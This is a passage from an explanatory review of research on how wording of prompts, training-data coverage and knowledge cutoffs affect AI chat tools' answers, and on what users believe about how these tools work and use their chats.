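Faghih and colleagues used about eight paraphrases per problem, which explains part of the difference. If Qwen2.5's failures were independent, going from 8 versions to 20 would raise its 22 percent to about 45, still well below 71. The rest probably comes from the kind of rewording, since a plain paraphrase changes a problem less than turning it into a story or a program. Qwen3 8B's two scores on the original wording, 93 and 48 percent, are so far apart that the set-ups must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the reasoning mode or the limit on answer length.

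Average accuracy can hide these changes. Faghih and colleagues compared each model's result on the original question with its most common result across all versions. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3 percent with the original wording and 38.4 percent when scored by its most common result. The two results differed on 13.9 percent of the questions, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, which the researchers counted as different results.

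On the maths problems, GPT-4.1's result differed in only 3.1 percent of cases. The figure fell to 2.0 percent when the researchers kept only paraphrases that GPT-5 also approved, so flawed paraphrases may have caused some of the differences.

Because a model that fails on one wording of a question often succeeds on another, Faghih and colleagues also asked models to write several paraphrases of a question before answering it. Six of seven models got more SimpleQA questions right, but the gains were small. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2 to 12.3 percent right, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent because it declined to answer far less often. A user who tried this would mostly get a guess where the tool had previously declined to answer.

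### Changing the instructions around a question

People are often told to ask a tool to act as an expert, or to be polite to it. Such advice changes only the instructions around the question. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested such changes with eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from past Law School Admission Tests. One prompt simply asked for the answer. Another described the model as an instructor with a perfect score and prescribed steps for eliminating wrong options. A third allowed only a single letter in reply. GPT-5 scored 98.8, 98.6 and 98.6 percent with these prompts, and Claude Opus 4 stayed between 97.8 and 98.0 percent. For both models, Ku showed statistically that any difference between prompts was smaller than 2 points.

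Two small models, which scored between 57 and 63 percent, also showed no significant difference between prompts, but their results varied too much to rule out a difference. One of them had scored 53, 60 and 70 percent with the three prompts on a separate 77-question exam, but that apparent effect disappeared on the larger set.

GPT-5 missed so few questions that its results had little room to vary. It missed about 12 of the 1,037 questions with the plain prompt and about 15 with each of the others, so switching from the plain prompt to the expert one could have changed the result on at most about 27 questions. GPT-5 was stable on this exam, but this result doesn't show how stable it would be on questions it gets right only half the time. Multiple-choice answers also hide differences in reasoning. Two replies can both pick option B for different reasons, which a user who wanted the reasons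 would notice.

Multiple-choice scores can also depend on how the options are phrased. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that rewording only the correct option raised scores by 5 to 9 points. The models tested had 70 to 120 billion parameters and were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their internal numbers. However, the researchers scored each option by the probability the model gave to its text, while a person using a chat tool would ask it to choose.

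Wording can have a larger effect on harder questions. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, from the Wharton School, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 198 doctoral-level science questions, running every prompt 100 times per question. One version began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o did about equally well with both over the whole set. But its success rate differed by 63 percentage points between the two prompts on one question, and by 61 points in the opposite direction on another. With 100 runs of each prompt, chance would keep most such gaps below about 14 points, so the largest ones are not due to chance.

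Meincke and colleagues could not explain why politeness or orders affected the answers to particular questions. A user who finds that "please" helped with one chemistry question therefore has no basis for expecting it to help with the next. She would be wrong to conclude either that politeness generally helps or that it makes no difference.

An instruction about how to format the answer had a more consistent effect. Removing it lowered the share of questions that GPT-4o got right on all 100 runs by 8.6 percentage points, but hardly changed the share it got right on more than half of the runs. The instruction seems to have made GPT-4o more reliable on questions it could already answer, without helping it answer others.

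### Rewording that changes the request

A tenant who asks whether her landlord "can" raise her rent by 9 percent would expect the same answer if she asked whether he "is allowed to". If she asks for this year's limit instead, she has made a different request, and if she adds that she signed the lease twenty years ago, she has supplied a fact that might matter. In both cases, a different answer would often be appropriate. Studies of prompt sensitivity do not always separate changes like these from rewording that keeps the meaning the same.

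In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of 127 genes with borderline evidence that their activity differed between two kinds of tissue, and asked each model to choose the 20 most worth following up. Each model gave nearly identical lists when Riasat repeated the same prompt ten times. When Riasat compared the lists from two prompts, they had 17 genes in common for GPT-5.2, 3 for Gemini and all 20 for Claude. Divided by the number of genes on either list, these overlaps were 0.74, 0.08 and 1.00.

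Gemini's list changed drastically between two prompts, but the prompts set different criteria. One asked the models to use both the size of the difference and the statistical evidence for it, while the other told them to rank mainly by size and use the evidence only to break ties. A careful analyst would also have changed the list, and Riasat acknowledges that the results may partly reflect this shift in criteria. Claude's perfect consistency is not reassuring either, because its choices on the same kind of task had nothing in common with the list from a standard statistical analysis. On another ranking prompt, it returned 20 gene names per run that did not appear in the table.

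Rewording can also change the answers models give to medical questions. Alkaeed reworded exam questions and compared the answers of general models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 with those of models trained on medical text. The models mostly handled synonyms but failed more often when the sentences were rearranged. In one example, a 72-year-old smoker has a cough, breathlessness and a barrel chest, which point to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. When words were replaced with synonyms, a model still gave that diagnosis but ignored the required answer format. When the sentences were rearranged, it diagnosed fluid in the lungs.

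A doctor would want the same diagnosis from both versions. But Alkaeed used software to choose the synonyms, and one substitution he lists replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope", so some of the rewordings may have described the patient poorly. Older research he cites also found that adding distracting sentences to clinical questions lowered the performance of two small models by 20 and 38 percent, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more stable. Distracting sentences don't change the correct answer, but they add information that can mislead people too.

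A change in wording that should make no difference may still give the model a hint, as the names "max" and "min" did for Gemma. A user can learn to spot misleading names in her prompts more easily than she can learn for which questions adding "please" changes the answer.

### Which models and tasks still show the effect

The effect of wording is clearest in small models. Faghih and colleagues tested six versions of Qwen3 on the maths problems. The result on the original question differed from the most common result for 17.7 percent of the problems in the smallest version, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and for 4.1 percent in the largest, which has 32 billion. Letting the models reason at length also reduced the effect but did not remove it.

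The kind of task matters at least as much. GPT-4o's result changed in this sense for 2.9 percent of the maths problems but for 19.1 percent of the short factual questions, many of which it could not answer reliably in any wording. Wording should matter most when a model is about equally likely to be right or wrong. If rewording changes the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every question, a change large enough to move one question from 50 to 73 percent would move another that starts at 99 percent only up to 99.6 or down to 97. Thakur and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured a model's confidence by the probabilities it gave its own words. Rewording made 38.1 percent of its low-confidence right answers wrong, compared with 18.5 percent of its high-confidence ones.

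Newer models have been fairly stable in tests of judgement, at least on average. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between helping a person or animal in little danger and saving an object that was about to be damaged. In one case, rain starts to fall on a spaniel in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour. The researchers paraphrased 262 of these prompts and ran them on four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. Depending on the model, the change in the share of answers that put the living creature first ranged from a 6-point fall to a 2-point rise, and none of the changes was statistically reliable. For one model, the margin of error ran from a 22-point fall to a 10-point rise, so paraphrasing could still have a sizeable effect on that model.

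Changing the content had a much larger effect in the same project. When Li and colleagues edited the models' written reasoning to include a general rule that people and animals come before property, the share of answers that put the creature first rose by 19 to 38 percentage points. Reminders of the facts changed that share by about 5 points or less.

*PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models bring up stored memories where they do not belong, reports a similar check on 50 prompts. After paraphrasing, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate went from 36 to 34 percent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68 to 76 percent. The larger change is only four cases, so it could be chance. Both studies compare averages, which can hide large differences on single questions. GPT-4o's average also stayed steady while its results on single questions changed by 60 points.

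Almost all of this research uses questions with one correct answer or a choice between fixed options, because those are easy to mark. Thakur and colleagues point out that their results may not carry over to summaries and other long texts. For example, the writer with the two-page memo might ask the tool to "cut" or "summarise" it to one page, and she would probably consider these the same request. The tool might still drop the legal department's reservation more often with one wording than with the other.

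## What do users know about the training data, and why does it matter?

Some phrasings occur far more often than others in the training data, which probably explains part of why wording affects a tool's answers. Tasks, places and opinions are also covered unevenly, and the data ends at the knowledge cutoff. A user who knew this could predict some of a tool's mistakes, but developers publish little about their training data, and many users have a mistaken idea of where the answers come from.

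### Common tasks and common answers

A system trained to predict the next word in internet text should do best at whatever is common there, even in tasks where frequency shouldn't matter. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with simple puzzles such as shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide puzzle hints. The same method decodes a shift of 13 and a shift of 2, but the shift of 13 is about 60 times more common in web text.

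GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of sentences encoded with a shift of 13 and 2 percent of those encoded with a shift of 2. Its mistakes could be fluent. In one test with a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The table shows the same pattern in other tasks.

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 correct | Rare version | GPT-4 correct |
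|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 13 | 51% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Spell a word from a list of words | Take the first letters | 76% | Take the second letters | 3% |
| Sort a list of words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Multiply a number, then add | × 9/5, + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | × 7/5, + 31 | 0% |

Some rare versions of a task may be harder for reasons other than rarity, since people also find it awkward to sort words backwards. McCoy and colleagues tested this with lists of numbers. Web text mentions ascending and descending order at broadly similar rates, and GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions (82 and 80 percent).

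The commonness of the correct answer matters as well. With the shift of 13, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51 percent when the hidden sentence was ordinary news prose to 13 percent when it was an unlikely string of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, by which the best answer is the one with the highest value of

P(coded text given the answer) × P(answer)

Only one sentence fits a coded text exactly, so how common that sentence is in English should make no difference. But a model estimates the fit imperfectly, so several candidates remain possible. Suppose the correct sentence fits the coded text 20 times better than a near miss. If both sentences are equally common in English, the correct one gets a probability of 20/21, or 95 percent. If the near miss is 100 times more common, the odds become 100 to 20 in its favour, and the probability of the correct sentence drops to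 17 percent. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models make errors as if they did this calculation, not that they literally carry it out.

Reasoning models have reduced the problem. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1. It spelled words from the first letters of other words with 100 percent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 percent accuracy, but it used far more hidden reasoning for the second letters. The gap between common and rare versions of a task returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, such as by having o1 sort words that all began with "i". On ciphers, its accuracy still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely sentences to 92 percent for the most likely.

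Much stronger models have since replaced o1, and a tool that can run a short program will decode any shift correctly, so users in late 2026 are unlikely to run into these failures. The o1 results suggest that commonness affects accuracy mainly on tasks hard enough to cause mistakes. The effect still appears in *FreqBLiMP* (2026), which tests whether models prefer the grammatical sentence in a pair. For one kind of passive sentence, models without training on human feedback did so 80 percent of the time when the words were common and 66 percent when they were very rare. For some other constructions, rare words made almost no difference.

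A user could learn from this work to check the result more carefully when she asks for an unusual version of a familiar task. Judging exactly how unusual a task is would be harder, even for experts. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so McCoy and colleagues estimated frequencies from C4, a public collection of web text. A shift of 13 is the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 (82 percent) and 3 (76 percent). McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents than C4.

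### Places and viewpoints with thin coverage

Some groups of people write a disproportionate share of the text on the web. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), on the use of language models in social research, argues that models tend to reflect the views of English-speaking, educated and affluent people, and that they simulate the views of rural people and speakers of minority languages less accurately. Gero makes a similar point about the typically white, western and male viewpoint of web-trained models. Someone who asks a tool what objections farmers might raise to a new road may therefore get a list based more on what other people have written about farmers than on farmers' own words. The list would read just as smoothly either way.

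Coverage also gets thinner as facts become more local. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, abolished its districts and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) used this reform to test what models had learned about an event that changed thousands of facts. GPT-6 could name the new province for each of the 29 old provinces that had been absorbed into a differently named one. When asked about renamed communes in questions that mentioned the reform, it gave the correct new name only 40 percent of the time. DeepSeek's model and several others were right at most 4 percent of the time. News reports probably repeated the list of new provinces many times, while the new name of any one commune may have appeared on only a few pages.

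The tenant's question about rent raises the same problem. A model's training data may include plenty of text about rent control in general and in the largest cities, but almost nothing about the rent limit in her city.

### A cutoff that is not a clean line

Phan and Nguyen's results show that users would often be wrong to assume a tool knows everything from before its knowledge cutoff and nothing from after it. They asked 67 models, in Vietnamese, which province a commune belonged to, giving its old address. Each question came in three versions: a plain one, one with a phrase such as "as of" and a recent month, and one that mentioned the reform. They counted a model as having learned about the reform if it gave the new province for at least half of the questions that mentioned it. Only 20 models passed, and just one of those was among the 26 that the researchers could download and run themselves.

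Most of the 20 models did not use what they had learned unless the question prompted them to. Fourteen gave only the new province in at most 11 percent of their answers to the plain questions. With only a date added to the questions, six models got every one right. A user who received the old province from one of these models might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that its training data ended before July 2025.

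An address that names an abolished district may prompt a model to give the old province, so Phan and Nguyen also asked about communes by their post-reform names, without mentioning a district. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then usually gave the new province first, which suggests that they had interpreted the earlier questions as referring to the pre-reform map. DeepSeek's model still gave the old province for 82 percent of the commune names that had also existed before the reform.

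Many products put today's date in the system prompt, but this doesn't reliably solve the problem. In a further experiment with reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68 to 100 percent of their answers when the date was there. Putting the date in the question itself worked better. With reasoning on and "as of" plus the date in the question, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone. Users can add the date themselves, but doing so can introduce other errors. Adding a date led two models, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, to place some communes that the reform had not affected in a neighbouring province, which lowered their accuracy on such communes by about 20 points.

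Mentioning the event is even riskier, because it can prompt a guess. MiniMax-M3 named none of the new provinces when asked plainly, but 43 percent of them when the question mentioned the reform. Adding only a date hardly helped, so the model was probably guessing which neighbouring province had taken over the old one.

A chatbot may give the wrong date when a user asks for its training cutoff. *Conversations over Clicks* (2025) describes a researcher who kept a journal of learning a new subject with a chatbot. The chatbot gave its cutoff as December 2022, but the true date was December 2023. Most of the information it gave her dated from 2019 to 2021, but some fragments could only have come from 2023. She found this distressing because the chatbot had subtly drawn attention away from judging which information was reliable.

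Web search lets a tool answer questions about events after its cutoff if it searches, finds the right page and relies on it. Phan and Nguyen tested the last step by giving models passages to read. Seven small models that had not learned about the reform answered 71 to 98 percent of questions correctly when given a passage written after it. When they were also given an old passage, 14 to 30 percent of their answers were out of date. Stating the date of each passage helped by at most 4 points. Five models that already had the new information gave outdated answers at most 5 percent of the time. These models were also larger or came from other companies, so the difference may not be due to their training data.

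A search for the tenant's city could easily return both last year's limit and this year's. Whether the tool picks the right one may depend on what it learned in training, which she cannot see.

### Where users think answers come from

Zhang and colleagues, in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, give the fullest account of what ordinary users believe, although it dates from 2023. They first read 200 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared through a browser extension. Users had given away personal details about themselves and others, sometimes because ChatGPT asked for them. The researchers then interviewed 19 users about what happens to a message after they send it, and some participants drew the process. From the interviews, the researchers identified three models that users had of how answers arise.

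Four participants saw ChatGPT as magic. In their view, a message goes in, something happens, and an answer comes out. One said she had never thought about it before.

Eight users held the "super searcher" model, in which ChatGPT looks up keywords and combines what it finds. Some of them thought fixed rules or even human staff were also involved.

Six users, all with technical backgrounds, saw the tool as a "stochastic parrot", a phrase for a system that strings words together by probability. They understood that a single trained model writes the whole answer, without a separate step for gathering information.

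These mental models lead to different expectations. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT as a super searcher will assume that some page supports each statement, that last week's news is available, and that the tool will return nothing if no answer exists. All three assumptions are wrong when a language model answers without web search, because it writes a plausible answer whether or not its training data contained the fact. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT as magic has no basis for any of these predictions and may approach each answer without expectations.

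The super searcher idea appears in other studies too. In *Impact of Criterion-Based Reflection on Prospective Physics Teachers' Perceptions of ChatGPT-Generated Content* (2024), trainee teachers most often described ChatGPT as a database, and some compared it to Google. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), some of the 63 students asked about AI's mistakes thought that the model looks for the closest match in a stored set of data. In *How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (2023), participants used a chat tool next to ordinary web results, and several wrongly believed that the chat answers came from those results. Now that many tools do search the web, users have a harder time telling which answers come from a search and which from training alone.

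Even people who know that ChatGPT was trained on huge amounts of web text can be unsure what that text included. Interviewees in *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024) did not know whether ChatGPT had access to subscription journals and books. This matters to anyone who uses such a tool to find out what the medical literature says, because the training data may include a newspaper report of a study but not the study itself.

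### What happens to a user's own chats

Zhang and colleagues also found that participants had two mental models of what a company does with users' messages. Eight thought the company used their input to learn which answers people liked, so that the system would give similar answers to similar questions in future. Ten thought their messages themselves became training data that could influence later answers. The first view resembles training on human feedback, but people who held it found it hard to imagine that a model might later repeat something they had typed. One could not see how the zip code in her message could affect a future response.

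Of the ten who thought of their messages as training data, eight expected them to improve a model that everyone shares and two expected them to improve a personal one. One of the two had noticed that the answers got much better during a conversation. They did, but the improvement came from the earlier messages in the conversation, not from training. Stored notes from past conversations can now give the same impression over weeks.

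Only five of the 19 participants knew that they could opt out of having their conversations used for training. At the time, opting out in the settings also meant giving up the chat history, which several participants did not want to do. OpenAI offered a form that let users opt out and keep their history, but the link was in a help article and none of the participants found it on their own. According to *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025), OpenAI separated the two settings in April 2024.

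Since then, company policies have mostly shifted towards more training on chats. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on users' conversations only if they opted in (*User Privacy and Large Language Models*, 2025). Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You*, found that every major provider now trains on consumer chats by default. With at least two of them, one thumbs-up or thumbs-down click cancels a user's opt-out for the whole conversation. A user who has opted out and then rates a bad answer about her health may therefore let the company train on that entire conversation.

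Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 3,270 UK adults for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* and found that most did not know that companies can train models on their data or that users can opt out. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) also studied UK users in *Hoovered up as a data point*. According to the summary of their results in *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025), many participants had mistaken expectations about what opting out or deleting data would do.

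People who know about the opt-out often distrust it or do not understand it. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 354 US adults who turn to chatbots for emotional support to imagine a chatbot with a given privacy control. Each participant rated four of nine controls. The training opt-out was rated lowest for feeling protected, and its odds of a higher rating were about a quarter of those for a button that deletes a conversation. Some participants did not know how training works, and one was unsure whether her information "trains only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot". Others feared that their words would turn up in strangers' conversations whatever setting they chose. Because the comparison is with the delete button, it does not show that the opt-out made people feel less protected than having no control at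 all.

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), a small study of students, one participant who kept the default setting explained that she had already removed the important information from her messages. Doing this protects users less than it seems to. Wang and colleagues asked 240 people to judge whether a model could infer a writer's age, income, location or other traits from short texts. The participants did little better than chance, and their rewrites blocked the inference 28 percent of the time.

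A user's own chats make up a tiny fraction of any model's training data, so these misunderstandings matter more for privacy than for predicting answers. They can still mislead users about how the tool behaves. For example, someone who thinks a thumbs-down immediately trains the tool will expect a better answer when she asks again the next day.

### What researchers have measured and what they assume

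The studies of opting out show that people lack a specific piece of knowledge, but there is much less direct evidence that users do not know what a model learned from or when its knowledge ends. Researchers seem rarely, if ever, to have asked users of a particular tool for its cutoff date and checked their answers. Testing whether users know which sources a model learned from would be nearly impossible for most products, because the researchers would not know the sources themselves.

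Tests of AI literacy cover training data only in general terms. A sample question in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) asks which statement about generative AI is false, and one of the true statements is that its output depends heavily on the quality and scope of its training data. Someone could answer correctly without knowing whether her tool has any information about her city. General knowledge may still be useful. *GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) presents a 20-question test of knowledge about generative AI. Learners' scores predicted how well they did on tasks with AI help better than their ratings of their own skill did.

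Another approach is to ask people to explain a model's wrong answer and see whether they mention training data. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), only 13 percent of students at first blamed a model's wrong output on its training data. Others thought the model had searched the web badly or failed to translate what it found into Finnish. After the students had trained a small model themselves, the share blaming training data rose to 38 percent. Few students thought of training data unprompted at first, but more may have known about it.

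Some groups of users think a lot about training data. All 18 academics interviewed for *Not a Swiss Army Knife* (2024) raised concerns about ChatGPT's training data, including bias, copyright and outdated information. They knew the data stopped at some date, but the study did not test whether they knew which one.

Many users therefore seem to have the wrong idea of where answers come from, and most seem not to know how companies use their chats. It is mostly an assumption that users are unaware of the cutoff or of the viewpoints that dominate the data. Gero, for instance, argues that users need to know about a model's viewpoint to form a good mental model, but does not measure whether they know about it. The assumption is plausible, and the stakes are high if it is right. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) found that between 63 and 70 percent of respondents at least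 somewhat trusted the accuracy of what language models told them about elections, public services, health, climate change and legal matters. Some of this information, such as candidates, opening hours and rent limits, can change after a model's cutoff.

### What anyone outside the company can find out

Users who want to know more about the training data will find little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a yearly assessment, scored companies that develop large AI models on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, and training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least. Part of the fall may come from changes in the index, which added new criteria and rated Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But among the six companies in every edition, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place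 in 2023 to fifth and sixth, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* adds that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's template asks for the main public and licensed data collections, the most heavily used web domains, and whether the company trained on its own users' data or on text written by other models. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025, and the Commission could begin imposing fines in August 2026. In late 2026, a user can therefore expect a summary for a newly released model but not necessarily for an older one.

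A summary of this kind could correct some beliefs about chats, since the company has to state whether it trains on them. It would help the tenant much less, because under the template large companies are asked to list only the top 10 percent of the domains they collected, by volume of text, and her city's website may well be too small to appear. Even if it did appear, the list would not show which pages the company collected or when.

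Users can inspect the training data of fully open models much more closely. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, publishes the complete training data of its Olmo models along with the models themselves. In 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that searches this data, which totals several trillion tokens, for text that matches a model's answer word for word. Within seconds, it highlights the longest and most distinctive matches in the answer and shows the training documents that contain them.

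A match in OLMoTrace shows that a phrase was in the training data, but not that the matching document caused the answer or is right. The lack of a match also proves little, because a model can express a true fact in new words. OLMoTrace helps a user check an answer she already has, but she would have to trace many answers before she could predict the next one. It also works only with models whose developers publish all their training data, which the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not.

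Researchers do not seem to have tested whether lay users predict a tool's answers better after reading any such disclosure. Of the facts a company could state, the cutoff date is probably the easiest to use, because anyone can compare it with the date of an event. But companies rarely provide cutoff dates, so Phan and Nguyen could not check whether stated dates predict which models had learned about the reform. Their results also suggest how a correct date could mislead users. If the tenant read that her tool's training data ended two months after her city announced the new limit, she would have reason to trust the tool's figure, but it might still give her the old one.

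## Do users come to understand the tool by using it?

Companies disclose so little about their language tools that most people can learn what a tool will do only by using it. Practice helps somewhat. Long-term users seem to get good results slightly more often than newcomers, and participants in one experiment got better at spotting a system's mistakes during it. But people mostly learn about faults they can see, and seeing them often requires some knowledge of the subject. Practice does much less to correct wrong ideas about the tool that cause no visible trouble, and many users start with such ideas.

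### The ideas people start with

Li, Kim and Lou (*Into the black box*, 2026) analysed focus groups in which laypeople discussed how chatbots work. Participants built their folk theories by interpreting terms they had heard, drawing conclusions from the chatbot's replies and comparing chatbots to familiar objects. These theories also shaped how they used chatbots. Technical terms can mislead as easily as comparisons. "Machine learning", for example, might suggest that the machine learns from each user as it goes along, which current language models do not do.

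Some people lack the words for a more accurate description. In CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, a study by a news and technology research centre, interviewees in the United States and India fell back on words for human activities, such as "thinking", to describe how chatbots process information. They may not have believed that chatbots think, since people also say that a slow computer is thinking.

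Even people who work in technology often compare chatbots to search. In 2025, Brachman and colleagues studied 24 employees of a large international technology company who looked up information with an agentic chatbot, one that can take steps on a user's behalf. According to *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), a summary of the study, 17 of them talked about search when describing the chatbot, and only 9 mentioned concepts such as large language models. The comparison was partly right, because the chatbot did look for sources. But many participants judged its answers more by simple signs such as length than by the credibility of the sources, and they were often confident in wrong answers. Sixteen wanted to know more about the system's reasoning, but only 11 of them opened the details the chatbot already offered.

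People also bring habits from older tools. Hoefer's voice-controlled calendar could follow a long account even when the speaker told events out of order or corrected an earlier remark, but some of the 18 participants dictated one short statement at a time, such as "9 am ate breakfast". One participant who had used Zoom's automatic transcripts assumed they had to "speak like a computer". Another felt rushed because Siri prompts people who pause, and entered events one by one because people fill in calendars that way by hand.

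Hoefer reports that some participants later switched to a more conversational style. A few tested the limits with odd commands, such as moving every event by an hour, but most did not experiment. The cautious speakers had little reason to experiment, since their short statements presumably worked well enough. Someone who expects too little of a tool may never find out, because that mistake doesn't lead to failures the way expecting too much soon does. Hoefer suggests giving users a practice area with a long sample narrative that they can run and change.

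Designers can also adapt the tool to the user. *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2025) found that people held conflicting mental models of the same information-seeking dialogue system. Adapting the system's behaviour to each user's model, even implicitly, made conversations more efficient and more successful.

Technical knowledge does not protect people from folk theories either. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that researchers and policymakers hold them alongside accurate technical accounts, and that each theory contains some truth. Developers do train language models to predict the next word, so some people conclude that the tools are "just autocomplete" and dismiss what they can do when connected to search or other software. Other people think a model is the average of the internet and assume that bland answers are unavoidable.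 Lin attributes much of the blandness to companies' choices and notes that prompts and settings can change it, but users who think it is unavoidable have no reason to try.

Lin also describes opposite mistakes about memory, in which some people think a tool remembers everything about them and others think it remembers nothing. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy and the tool takes it into account ten messages later. This shows only that the allergy is still in the conversation. She would have to start a new conversation to find out whether the product had stored it.

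### Trying one prompt after another

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of how beginners write prompts, is now dated. Its participants had no AI expertise and used BotDesigner, a program the researchers had built. BotDesigner lets people create chatbots based on GPT-3 by writing instructions in ordinary language, according to the *Community Perspective* page of Schmidt Sciences, a funder of the research. The participants tried prompts haphazardly, generalized from single successes and expected the tool to read instructions as a person would.

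The last two habits are related. If a new colleague follows an instruction correctly once, she has probably understood it and will follow it again, so one success is good evidence. A language tool may follow an instruction on one attempt and fail to follow it on the next because its output is sampled. Expecting a tool to interpret instructions as a person would is less of a mistake with current models, but one success is still weak evidence for any task that a tool gets right only some of the time.

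Suppose a tool succeeds at a task 60 percent of the time however the user words her request. After each bad answer, she adds a phrase such as "be careful" or "think like an expert" and tries again. If she tries five phrases, she can expect about three to seem to work. She may keep using those for years, much as Norman's calculator users kept pressing CLEAR. The habit takes a few seconds each time. It does more harm if she checks an answer less carefully because she asked the tool to be careful.

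Older software gives users a clearer signal when they go wrong, because it rejects commands it cannot process. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) studied 16 people who asked an AI assistant for help with software. One said that finding the right words was not difficult because the assistant "was accepting anything I typed". Another thought it worked like a search engine. One participant who typed in keywords from the task needed several rounds of clarification to make progress. Only two of the 16 got the output they wanted, and both had broken the task into steps and written their prompts accordingly. The participants had guidelines for writing prompts, but called them "not necessary" because it was faster to try again. The researchers compare this to the "active user paradox", in which people skip instructions that would save them time because they want to get on with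 their work.

People who write prompts at work can be very persistent without being much more systematic. For *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise*, Desmond and Brachman (2024) collected three weeks of logs from 1,712 users of a company's internal platform in 2023 and analysed 57 long sessions in which someone kept revising prompts for one task. The sessions lasted 43 minutes on average, and users typically submitted a new version in less than a minute. Of the 1,523 edits, 22 percent changed several parts of the prompt at once, and about a fifth came with a change of settings, often a switch to a different model.

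Users who changed the wording, the example and the model together could not tell which change had improved the answer. The most common edit, which Desmond and Brachman counted 602 times, reworded part of the prompt but kept roughly the same meaning. Such rewording can change individual answers for no reason anyone can explain, so users could easily have drawn false lessons from it. Eleven percent of all edits undid or restored an earlier one, as did 40 percent of the edits to instructions about what the model should do when it lacks the answer. Desmond and Brachman suggest that users may have forgotten what their earlier attempts produced, or were unsure what would help.

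These figures probably make prompt writing look harder than it usually is, because the researchers chose long sessions with many edits, which left out anyone whose first prompt worked. The users also cared more about getting a working prompt than about understanding the model, and changing three things at once can be a quick way to get one.

Experienced users may come to expect the opposite of what the beginners in the 2023 study expected. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to write instructions for a long project, once for a human colleague and once for an AI system. The professionals gave the colleague a "compass" (the goals, the reasons behind them and room to explore) and the AI "railway tracks" (detailed steps and rules meant to prevent any deviation).

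One participant wrote instructions for exploring a possible new product, one version for a colleague and one for an AI. The AI's version contained everything in the colleague's, plus a long note telling it to report every day on what it had discovered, where it was stuck and what it would do next, and never to make assumptions. This participant expected an AI to "just steamroll right ahead". Others thought it would follow instructions literally and miss the point. But they also regarded its time as free, so they were willing to give it far more background than they would ask a colleague to read.

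Petridis and colleagues did not have participants run their instructions, because they wanted to isolate what people believed, so the study can't show whether detailed instructions improved the AI's work. Users will also find it hard to test such beliefs. The company's prompt writers made about 27 edits per analysed session, while someone whose AI works on a project for a day sees one result a day. A professional who learned to write detailed instructions for an older system may keep doing so long after a newer one could work from general direction.

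### What a word game taught its players

Some researchers have used games to study learning, since games let people fail repeatedly without consequences. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2020) used a game called Passcode, in which one player gives one-word hints and the other guesses the target word. The hints came from WordBot, an AI agent that the researchers had trained on word-association data and connected to a large database of everyday facts.

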